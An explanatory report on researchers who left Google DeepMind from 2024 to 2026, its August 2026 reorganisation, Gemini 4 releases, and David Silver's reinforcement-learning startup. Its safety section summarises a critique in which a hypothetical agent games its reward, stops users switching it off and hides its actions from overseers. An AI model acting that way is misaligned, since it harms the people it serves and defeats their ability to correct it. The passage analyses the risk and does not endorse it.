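# Senior departures from Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026: David Silver and others, and the reasons they gave

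## Who left Google DeepMind between 2024 and 2026, and who runs it now?

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and one of the few organisations that build the most advanced AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, many of its best-known researchers left. Some founded companies, and others joined competitors, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive but stayed at the company in another role.

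DeepMind started as an independent London company. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 (Fortune, 2019), along with Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and for years afterwards DeepMind was known mostly for research. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google also had a separate research team in California, Google Brain, whose members helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models (AI models trained first to predict text written by people). In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two groups under Hassabis and named the result Google DeepMind.

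The merged laboratory had a product to build, Gemini, which is Google's family of AI models and the app that runs on them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with current and former staff to describe a laboratory increasingly organised around improving and selling Gemini, at the expense of open-ended science. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and then found themselves building products for Google. For example, Nolan cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the researchers who wrote the main AlphaFold paper to other work within a year. Many went to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs for Google's parent, Alphabet.

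### The main exits

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat were leaving, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a post by Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis. The names of two colleagues who left with them come from press reports the same day, including Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The source for everyone else in the table is Nolan's article. It reports the exits as fact, which is good evidence that they happened, but it mostly doesn't say whether the news came first from the person leaving, from Google or from an unnamed source.

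| Date | Name | Role at Google | Destination | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Misha Laskin | Researcher | Reflection AI, as co-founder | Report by Nolan |
| 2024 | Ioannis Antonoglou | Researcher on AlphaGo | Reflection AI, as co-founder | Report by Nolan |
| Early 2026 | David Silver | Researcher behind AlphaGo | Ineffable Intelligence, as founder | Report by Nolan |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Co-lead of Gemini | OpenAI | Report by Nolan |
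| June 2026 | John Jumper | Co-lead of AlphaFold | Anthropic | Report by Nolan |
| Summer 2026 | Jonas Adler | Researcher on AlphaFold | Anthropic | Report by Nolan |
| Summer 2026 | Alexander Pritzel | Researcher on AlphaFold | Anthropic | Report by Nolan |
| August 2026 | Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | Discovery Loop, as co-founder | Company statement |
| August 2026 | Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow | Discovery Loop, as co-founder | Company statement |
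| August 2026 | Oriol Vinyals | Vice-president | Discovery Loop | Report by Axios |
| August 2026 | Quoc Le | Co-founder of Google Brain | Discovery Loop | Report by Axios |

Nolan also names two longtime DeepMind employees who left, Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki, who is now chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental. She doesn't say when either left, so neither is in the table.

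Despite these departures, Google DeepMind still hires more research and engineering staff than it loses, according to Zeki Data figures cited in Nolan's article. Zeki, a British firm, uses public information to track these staff at ten AI companies. At Google DeepMind, it counted about twelve arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki doesn't count managers and executives, so its figures may leave out some of the people in the table.

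### Why the dates are unclear

Most of the dates above are accurate only to within a season, partly because a researcher can stop working, formally resign and start a new job on three different days, many months apart. Sabbaticals are one cause of these gaps, and Silver was on one before he left. Someone who never returns from a sabbatical has in practice left on its first day, but remains on the staff until they resign, and outsiders usually learn of the departure around then or later.

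Contracts are the other cause. Garden leave is a paid notice period in which the leaver does no work and cannot start another job. A non-compete clause bars the leaver from working for a rival for a set time after the job ends. California law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, but English courts enforce them if they are reasonable in scope and protect a legitimate business interest. DeepMind started in London and still employs many of its researchers there, so these terms affect it more than they affect a laboratory in San Francisco.

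In the spring of 2025 former employees began to complain in the press about Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses. According to the accounts summarised in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, the clauses kept people, especially those who had worked on Gemini, from joining rivals such as OpenAI and Microsoft for at least six months, and some senior researchers faced a full year of paid garden leave. A former employee told Business Insider that few employers want to sign someone who can only start in a year, and that a year is "forever in AI".

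The best-known complaint came from Nando de Freitas, a former research director at DeepMind. He wrote on X that DeepMind staff kept contacting him in despair to ask how they could get out of their notice periods and non-compete clauses. He urged people not to sign such contracts, which he called an abuse of power. De Freitas by then worked at Microsoft, which was recruiting from DeepMind, so he had a professional interest in the matter. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-compete clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

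A move that became public in June 2026 could reflect a decision made in 2025, if the person had a London contract with a long restriction, or a few weeks earlier, if the contract was Californian. A cluster of exits in one month therefore may not be a response to something that happened that month.

### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

Google announced the change of leadership on Wednesday 5 August, when it published messages that Pichai and Hassabis had sent to staff. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and kept his post at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and, by Pichai's account, led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video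 games by trial and error. He now oversees the development of the Gemini models, research on frontier AI, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. He remains Google's chief AI architect.

Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, points out that nobody inherited the title of chief executive. The change is not only in the title, because the laboratory used to have its own chief executive and is now run by one of Pichai's senior vice-presidents.

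Hassabis told staff that he had worked all his life towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He felt it was now close and that it was critical to get the next steps right, so he was handing over daily operations to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from London, work with Pichai on global questions about AGI, and give more time to Isomorphic, since he regards human health as the most important use of AI. Pichai gave a similar account, writing that the two had long been discussing such a role and that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on matters outside the company.

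Pichai announced in the same message that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving. Their new venture, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Google is a founding investor and will supply computing power.

Martin Peers, writing in The Information that week, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day, while Hassabis served as its public face and scientific visionary. Nolan also wrote that the move formalised a shift. Hassabis's own message supports them, since he assured staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

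The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's digest of commentary, *Google* (2026), wrote that it was not clear what had happened but that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among the leadership. Her own explanation had more to do with Hassabis's temperament. He had always seemed to her a scientist paying lip service to commerce. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also noted the competing explanations, and stressed that leadership of Google's AI work had passed from London to California.

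The evidence for a falling-out is thin. Olson reports that unnamed people suspect one, but identifies no incident or subject of disagreement. The claim that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge is well supported by signed statements, although companies write such statements to reassure people and would not be expected to mention a dispute. Both accounts could be true, since a chief executive may gradually step back from daily management because of a disagreement.

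### Google's models before and after the change

The reorganisation came when Google's next major model was overdue. In May Pichai had said it would arrive in June, but the model, which most observers expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not appeared by 5 August. Unnamed people at the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. Alphabet's shares fell that day, by around 5% according to Nolan and 4% according to The Information. Some investors evidently took the news badly, but they learned of Hassabis's change of role and the loss of Dean's group at the same time, so the size of the fall can't show which worried them.

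Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead, then unveiled a new-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access at first, and that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release model checks. She also cited a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

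Artificial Analysis, which runs AI models through a fixed set of evaluations and combines the results into an index, gave Google's Argon 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's last model above the Flash class, more than seven months older, scored 30. The new score put Google back among the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon went on general release on 13 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the release in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

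Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, did even better. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first among all models, with 59 points. That score isn't comparable with Argon's 53, because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index the day before. On the new version, Carbon was 9 points ahead of Argon. Carbon was strongest in complex reasoning, knowledge and science, but did not lead in coding. The public got access to it on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

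Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave it a score of 61, one point above Carbon and third overall, and put its cost per task about 17% below Carbon's.

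Much of the work behind this recovery must have come before the reorganisation, and some of it probably before Shazeer left in June. Hassabis wrote in his message of 5 August that the laboratory was making great progress on Gemini 4, and Argon reached its first outside users only eight weeks later. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the recovery to the new structure, and Gemini 4's scores are weak evidence that Google can do without the people who left.

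Kavukcuoglu was still the executive presenting Google's models in late autumn. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the 18 November announcement, appeared under his name.

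## Why did David Silver leave, and what is he building?

David Silver ran the reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards to signal how well it did. Silver has argued for years that this is the way to build AI that goes beyond human knowledge. He left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

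### The exit

Silver's departure became public on 30 January, when Kahn (2026) reported it for Fortune in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed the departure and called Silver's contributions invaluable. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of Silver's plans said the laboratory had told staff he was leaving earlier that month. Silver had spent the preceding months on sabbatical and never formally returned.

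Some reports say Silver left in late 2025, including The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, which draws on the Financial Times. His sabbatical probably explains why reports give different dates. The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge still listed him under Google DeepMind for his 13 November talk, *The Era of Experience* (2025).

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, traced the company's history through Companies House, the UK business registry. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set it up in November 2025. Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind. Rose gave up significant control of the shares a month later and stepped down as a director in July. A company spokesperson described Rose as a friend who helped Silver get started, and said Silver doesn't consider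 him a cofounder. If Rose was acting for Silver from the start, as this account implies, Silver had probably made up his mind by November.

### His reasons

Kahn could not reach Silver, so his account of Silver's motives is second-hand. The unnamed source said Silver had told friends he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of working on the field's hardest problems, and that he saw superintelligence as the biggest of them. Silver may have felt he had drifted away from such problems at Google, since he reportedly spoke of returning to them, but the reported remark doesn't mention Google.

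Investors have since quoted Silver on his company, Ineffable, but not on his old employer. *The Superlearner*, a post by Index Ventures, one of his backers, quotes him as saying that Ineffable should be "representing the best of humanity, for humanity". That aspiration does not explain why he could not have done the work at Google.

Silver does not criticize Google in either of Kahn's two articles, and the parting looks friendly. Demis Hassabis, who has known him since they were students at Cambridge, publicly wished him well, and Google now supplies Silver's company with computing power. That business relationship also gives both sides reasons to be polite about each other.

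Some commentators interpret Silver's new company as a criticism of Google. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, wrote that Silver was rebuilding a team from the years before Google DeepMind reorganised around Gemini. This fits what current and former staff told Nolan about the decline of open-ended research. But Silver is an author of the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, and he argued against relying on language models on Google DeepMind's own podcast in April 2025, while he still worked there. The laboratory also backed his kind of research until late in his time there. He may have objected to Google's priorities, or he may simply have wanted a laboratory that did only his kind of research.

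Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 to learn about new work in reinforcement learning. According to the account Kahn cites, she also wanted her firm to be able to invest early if he ever left DeepMind. Flying Fish later made the first investment in his company.

### The argument for learning from experience

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees, and his views grew out of the programs he worked on there. AlphaGo learned from records of human Go games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. MuZero mastered games without being given the rules. Silver also worked on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, and on AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. In 2024, AlphaProof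 and another program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved enough International Mathematical Olympiad problems to reach the silver-medal standard.

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based a general argument on this record in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote the paper as a book chapter.

Companies train a language model to predict human text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, often using human raters who say which answers they prefer. Both stages depend on what people know. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a system competent at a huge range of tasks, but they see two limits. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. That text also doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented.

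Human ratings don't remove the limit, in their view, because the rater usually judges an answer before anyone has tried it. They call this "prejudgement". Suppose an AI system proposes an experiment and an expert rates it poorly because it looks pointless. Training then makes the system less likely to propose such experiments, even if this one would have worked. A system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

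Kahn's example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so unusual that expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory. If experts had rated AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they might well have rated this one poorly, and the program would have learned to avoid it. AlphaGo was instead rewarded for winning the game, so an unusual move could earn credit if it led to a win.

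Silver and Sutton want to extend this to the rest of the world through what they call grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the results of an action. For an AI tutor, the signal might be exam results, and for a system that designs materials, it might be the material's measured strength. People can also give grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good, but a chef's approval of the recipe on paper would not count.

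The systems they have in mind would also keep learning for months or years, instead of starting afresh with every conversation as a chatbot does, and so could work towards distant goals. They would act through software, instruments or robots as well as through text. They would plan using a world model, an internal simulation they build to predict the results of their actions. Their reasoning need not resemble human reasoning. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people moved past such ideas by testing them against the world.

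"Welcome to the Era of Experience" presents AlphaProof as the main sign that AI has begun to shift from learning from human data to learning from its own experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs, which human mathematicians had written over many years in a form that lets a computer check every step. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

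AlphaGo and AlphaProof both began with human material and then went beyond it. They are good evidence that a system can surpass what it learned from people by learning from results, but they offer little support for leaving out the human material altogether. AlphaZero did learn from scratch, but in board games, where the rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself.

Ineffable has taken a stronger position than Silver and Sutton, who wrote only that future systems would learn mostly from experience. Their wording allows for a system that begins as a language model. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, a lead investor, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training and no imitation.

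### What would the reward be?

A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but most of what people want from an AI, such as a good essay or a fair settlement of a dispute, has no obvious score for a system to maximise. Silver and Sutton concede that their earlier game-playing programs never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Language models took over partly because they could handle a wide range of tasks.

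Their solution is to let the reward change. A user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward calculated from measurements. In the simplest case this would be a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is something like hours of sleep or steps walked. The agent works on its own to raise the total. From time to time the user says how satisfied they are and the network changes the weights, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning.

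Silver and Sutton say themselves that their proposal is only a sketch. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, lists what they leave out: which observations should count as rewards, which reward should win when two conflict, and how the system should adjust the mix without drifting from what the user meant. These complaints are reasonable, because choosing how to weight the rewards is most of the difficulty, and Silver and Sutton report no experiment in which a system learned to do it for an open-ended task.

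Another objection is that language models already benefit from reinforcement learning, so nobody has to choose between the two. Developers let models run the code they write and learn from whether it works, and they reward correct answers in mathematics. Silver and Sutton cite such work by the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence for their view. But they argue that reinforcement learning on top of a language model leaves out much of what made the method powerful. They say the model relies on human examples instead of exploring, its tasks are mostly short, and it inherits any errors in human ways of thinking.

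That reply was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. Silver and Sutton wrote then that progress from human data alone was slowing. Language models have since improved a great deal, with reinforcement learning taking a growing part in their training. This supports Silver's view that learning from results matters, but it weakens the case for discarding human data as a starting point. Colleagues had doubts long before. Silver, Sutton and others published the paper *Reward is enough* in 2021. The following year, DeepMind's podcast presented Raia Hadsell, then the company's director of robotics, as unconvinced that reinforcement learning alone would lead to AGI.

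Ineffable may avoid part of the problem at first by training its agents in simulations, where a designer can build in a clear reward. *Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Lightspeed, the other lead investor, mentions "engineering environments", and Constantin describes agents acting inside simulated worlds. The company would still have to move from simulation to reality, a step Silver's earlier programs did not take.

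### Safety

Silver has supported the public statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the 2025 paper, he and Sutton acknowledge that their approach would increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

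They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. If its reward was badly chosen, users could correct it gradually, though they add that a perfect result isn't guaranteed. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow down an AI that was improving itself. This limit would be less reassuring at a company that trains its agents in simulations, which can run much faster than the physical world.

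On the April 2025 podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Silver about an AI told to minimise someone's resting heart rate, which it could do by killing them. He answered that human feedback should take priority over the measurements. He used the well-known thought experiment in which an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into them. If the system's overall goal were human well-being, he said, it would adjust once the paperclips began to cause distress. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right would need an enormous amount of research.

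The most detailed criticism came within weeks, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). Steven Byrnes agreed with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but argued that their plan for controlling it would fail. Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such agents safe motives, began with the fitness example. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent can raise the count by fixing the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the agent off.

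He argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available mixture of measurements leads to something terrible once a very capable agent pursues it. People also can't count on correcting the reward afterwards. Today a researcher who sees an agent misbehave turns it off, changes the reward and tries again. An agent that plans well enough would foresee this as an obstacle, and might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. Silver's answer about paperclips depends on human distress registering and changing the agent's goal before the agent can interfere.

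Another part of the criticism applies more to Ineffable than to the paper. Byrnes thinks people can place some trust in the friendly behaviour of current language models because these models learn their habits from human text. An agent that never imitated anyone would have to get its kindness from its reward, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that produces it. If Ineffable does without pre-training and imitation, as Sequoia describes, people would not have this reason to trust its agents.

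He also noticed a tension within Google DeepMind. While Silver was praising strategies humans would never have thought of, his colleagues were developing MONA, a training method intended to stop AI systems from carrying out long plans that their overseers can't understand. In Go, a move like AlphaGo's move 37 is harmless even if nobody understands it, but the MONA researchers were trying to prevent the same ability in an agent that controls money or machinery.

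The disagreement is about whether human correction will keep working as agents become more capable than the people correcting them. Neither side has an experiment that settles it. Byrnes expects the usual cycle of testing and fixing to work for a good while, so early success at Ineffable would be compatible with both views. He thinks a safe design probably exists and urged Silver to write down an actual reward function for others to examine. His criticism predates the company, so it doesn't cover anything Ineffable has designed.

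### The company so far

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding), which Kahn calls the largest ever in Europe. The French company Mistral, whose co-founder Arthur Mensch had also worked at DeepMind, raised €105 million in its seed round in 2023. While Ineffable was still negotiating its round, The Decoder reported that two Sequoia partners had flown to London to meet Silver, and that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were in talks to invest.

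The British government also bought a stake through its investment fund, Sovereign AI, which invested alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. *Sovereign AI invests in Ineffable Intelligence* (2026) announced the deal but gives no figure. The fund offers the start-ups it backs help with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the aim was for Britain to make AI, not only buy it from others.

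Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud as its main infrastructure supplier, so most of its computing power will probably come from there. The agreement gives Ineffable access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It was announced in June, not July as Kahn reports, since *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) both covered it on 16 June.

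In September Ineffable confirmed that six people had joined with the title of cofounder, although the company was by then ten months old. Four came from Google DeepMind:

- Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, will do the same for the whole company.
- Wojciech Czarnecki, who also worked on AlphaStar and studied how several AI agents learn to cooperate or compete, will oversee the science team. Nolan's article had placed him at another company, Fundamental.
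- Lasse Espeholt, who helped build Google's MetNet weather models, will take charge of computing and engineering strategy.
- Chris Apps, who managed large research projects at DeepMind, AlphaStar among them, will lead what the company calls "mission acceleration".

The other two are Gorham, the investor who had approached Silver in 2024, and Alexandre Laterre, formerly head of research at the London company InstaDeep. In 2025 Oh was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn infers from his appointment that Ineffable plans to automate part of its own research. The company still had no product in September, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the method works beyond games and mathematics.

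### Others who left to found laboratories

Ioannis Antonoglou, a reinforcement learning researcher who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, left DeepMind before Silver did. He started Reflection AI with Misha Laskin in 2024, and the company also says it is pursuing superintelligence. People have left OpenAI, Google's main rival, for similar reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to look for approaches beyond current language models. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, started Core Automation because he thinks AI must be able to keep learning after its release. Because researchers with such ideas have been leaving OpenAI too, Silver's exit is weak evidence of a problem specific to Google.

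## Who went to Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and why?

Most of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined a direct rival. Anthropic took 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, according to the Zeki figures in Nolan's article. Microsoft had already recruited heavily from DeepMind in late 2024 and 2025. Several people who left announced their moves in public posts, but few gave reasons, and the two most prominent, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, gave none.

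### Microsoft AI

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, was recruiting from DeepMind, which he had co-founded. He left Google in 2022, started Inflection, and moved to Microsoft in 2024 with several Inflection colleagues. His division makes Microsoft's consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Poaches Google’s DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot*).

In December 2024 Suleyman hired Dominic King, who had led DeepMind's health team, to run a health unit at Microsoft AI. Three other former DeepMind employees joined at the same time, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*. Early in 2025 Suleyman hired three scientists, Marco Tagliasacchi, Zalán Borsos and Matthias Minderer. *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Tagliasacchi and Borsos had led work on a Google tool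 that turns written material into a podcast with two AI hosts. Microsoft put them to work on audio.

A larger group became public in July 2025. The Financial Times counted at least 24 people who had moved from DeepMind to Microsoft in six months, according to Verdict. CNBC reported "around two dozen", a figure that Quartz traces to one unnamed source. The coverage names only a few of them:

- Amar Subramanya, a vice-president of engineering who had worked on the Gemini assistant, became a corporate vice-president at Microsoft AI.
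- Adam Sadovsky, a senior director at DeepMind who had spent almost 18 years at Google, took the same rank in June.
- Sonal Gupta was an engineering lead.
- Tim Frank was a product manager.

Some headlines called the whole group researchers, and others called them executives. Judging by these four, Microsoft mainly wanted people who knew how to build and run an AI assistant, which makes sense for a division trying to improve Copilot.

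Subramanya gave at least part of his reason in a LinkedIn post, which Windows Central also covered. He described the culture at Microsoft AI as "refreshingly low ego yet bursting with ambition" and compared it to a start-up. *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google’s Talent Pool*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, in which Suleyman offered recruits more money than DeepMind and the feel of a small company, and some recruits complained that DeepMind had become slow and hierarchical. People who have just changed jobs usually praise the new employer, so this is modest evidence about DeepMind.

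Subramanya stayed at Microsoft for less than five months. On 1 December 2025 Apple (2025) announced that he had become its vice-president of AI, in charge of its foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The press release does not quote him or give a reason for the move.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. He often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to a press report excerpted by OODA Loop. His memo to staff on 30 June named two recruits from Google DeepMind. Jack Rae had been a technical lead for Gemini's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and for reasoning in Gemini 2.5. Pei Sun had worked on the later stages of Gemini's training. The memo listed what each recruit had built but didn't give their reasons for joining.

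In July, The Information reported that Meta had hired three more people, Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du and Weiyue Wang. All three had worked on the version of Gemini that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Verdict noted that Meta had also hired Mat Velloso, who ran DeepMind's products for outside developers.

Meta's pay was extraordinary, although the exact sums are uncertain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeats a report of contracts worth $300 million. The figure describes what Meta was prepared to offer a few people, and doesn't show what Rae or anyone else from DeepMind earned.

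Google responded by raising pay. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who described a round of raises while Meta was making its offers, and later large retention and equity bonuses for some staff. Google also gave top researchers a special class of stock options that they could cash in sooner, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

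Rishabh Agarwal, who had moved from DeepMind to Meta in the spring of 2025, announced in August that he was leaving and would not join Meta's new superintelligence team. He wrote on X that after seven and a half years at Google Brain, DeepMind and Meta he felt drawn to "a different kind of risk", and went to the start-up Periodic Labs. Meta continued to attract people from DeepMind, ranking second only to Anthropic in the Zeki figures for the year to August 2026.

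### Noam Shazeer and OpenAI

Shazeer has now left Google twice. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Google was slow to release LaMDA, and in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he left in frustration to start a chatbot company, Character.AI, with his colleague Daniel de Freitas. Many people believe he also wrote an anonymous memo, later leaked, that described Google as too bureaucratic and cautious to succeed in AI.

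Google got Shazeer back in 2024 by paying a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, in a deal that also brought over some of his researchers. The payment was for the licence, although it is often described as the price of hiring Shazeer. Kahn writes that he is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Shazeer became a vice-president of engineering and one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

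Less than two years later, on 17 June 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. In the part of his post reproduced in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that it had been "a difficult decision to move on", that he was proud of the team at Google and that he looked forward to working with the one at OpenAI. He gave no reason. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) notes that it was unclear when he would stop working for Google.

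If Shazeer was frustrated with Google again when he left, it was probably for a different reason than in 2021, such as the pace of development or how Google made decisions. In 2021 he wanted Google to release a product it was holding back, but by 2026 it had released Gemini to an enormous public and he was helping to run it. Kahn did find some support for the earlier explanation among current and former employees, who routinely described the culture as bureaucratic and risk-averse.

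### John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel at Anthropic

Jumper announced his move two days after Shazeer announced his. He wrote on X that "after nearly nine years" he had decided to leave for Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Demis Hassabis, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, replied that their work on AlphaFold had changed the world. A Google spokesperson said the company was grateful for his contributions, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, which Kahn attributed to the two exits.

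Kahn has interviewed Jumper many times, but he is guessing at Jumper's motives. He doubts that money was the main one and thinks Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. Jumper had become interested in large language models as tools for science, and Amodei had recently said that Anthropic planned to do more in biology. Kahn also sensed that science had become less of a priority at Google DeepMind than it was before ChatGPT.

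Jumper's old project was also over, because DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, a DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves out of the team had happened more than a year earlier. The outside scientists quoted there mostly approved. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School. John Moult, who cofounded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, thought the company had achieved what it set out to do. In their view, a researcher in Jumper's position would have needed a new project wherever he worked.

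On 24 June Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Adler and Pritzel were going to Anthropic too. The report didn't include a statement of either man's reasons. Both had worked on AlphaFold, and some coverage took their move as a sign that Anthropic was expanding into science. *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (McCann, 2026) raises that possibility but also notes that Adler had lately worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pre-training. Google therefore lost two people who were building Gemini, one of them in coding, where it was furthest behind.

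Anthropic had also hired Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, from DeepMind in 2025.

### What colleagues said about the exits

The fullest explanations come from three current employees and one former employee who spoke anonymously to Nolan for her 10 August article, not from the famous leavers. They cited aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at being behind, and engineers rushing to join companies that were about to go public. One said, "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs."

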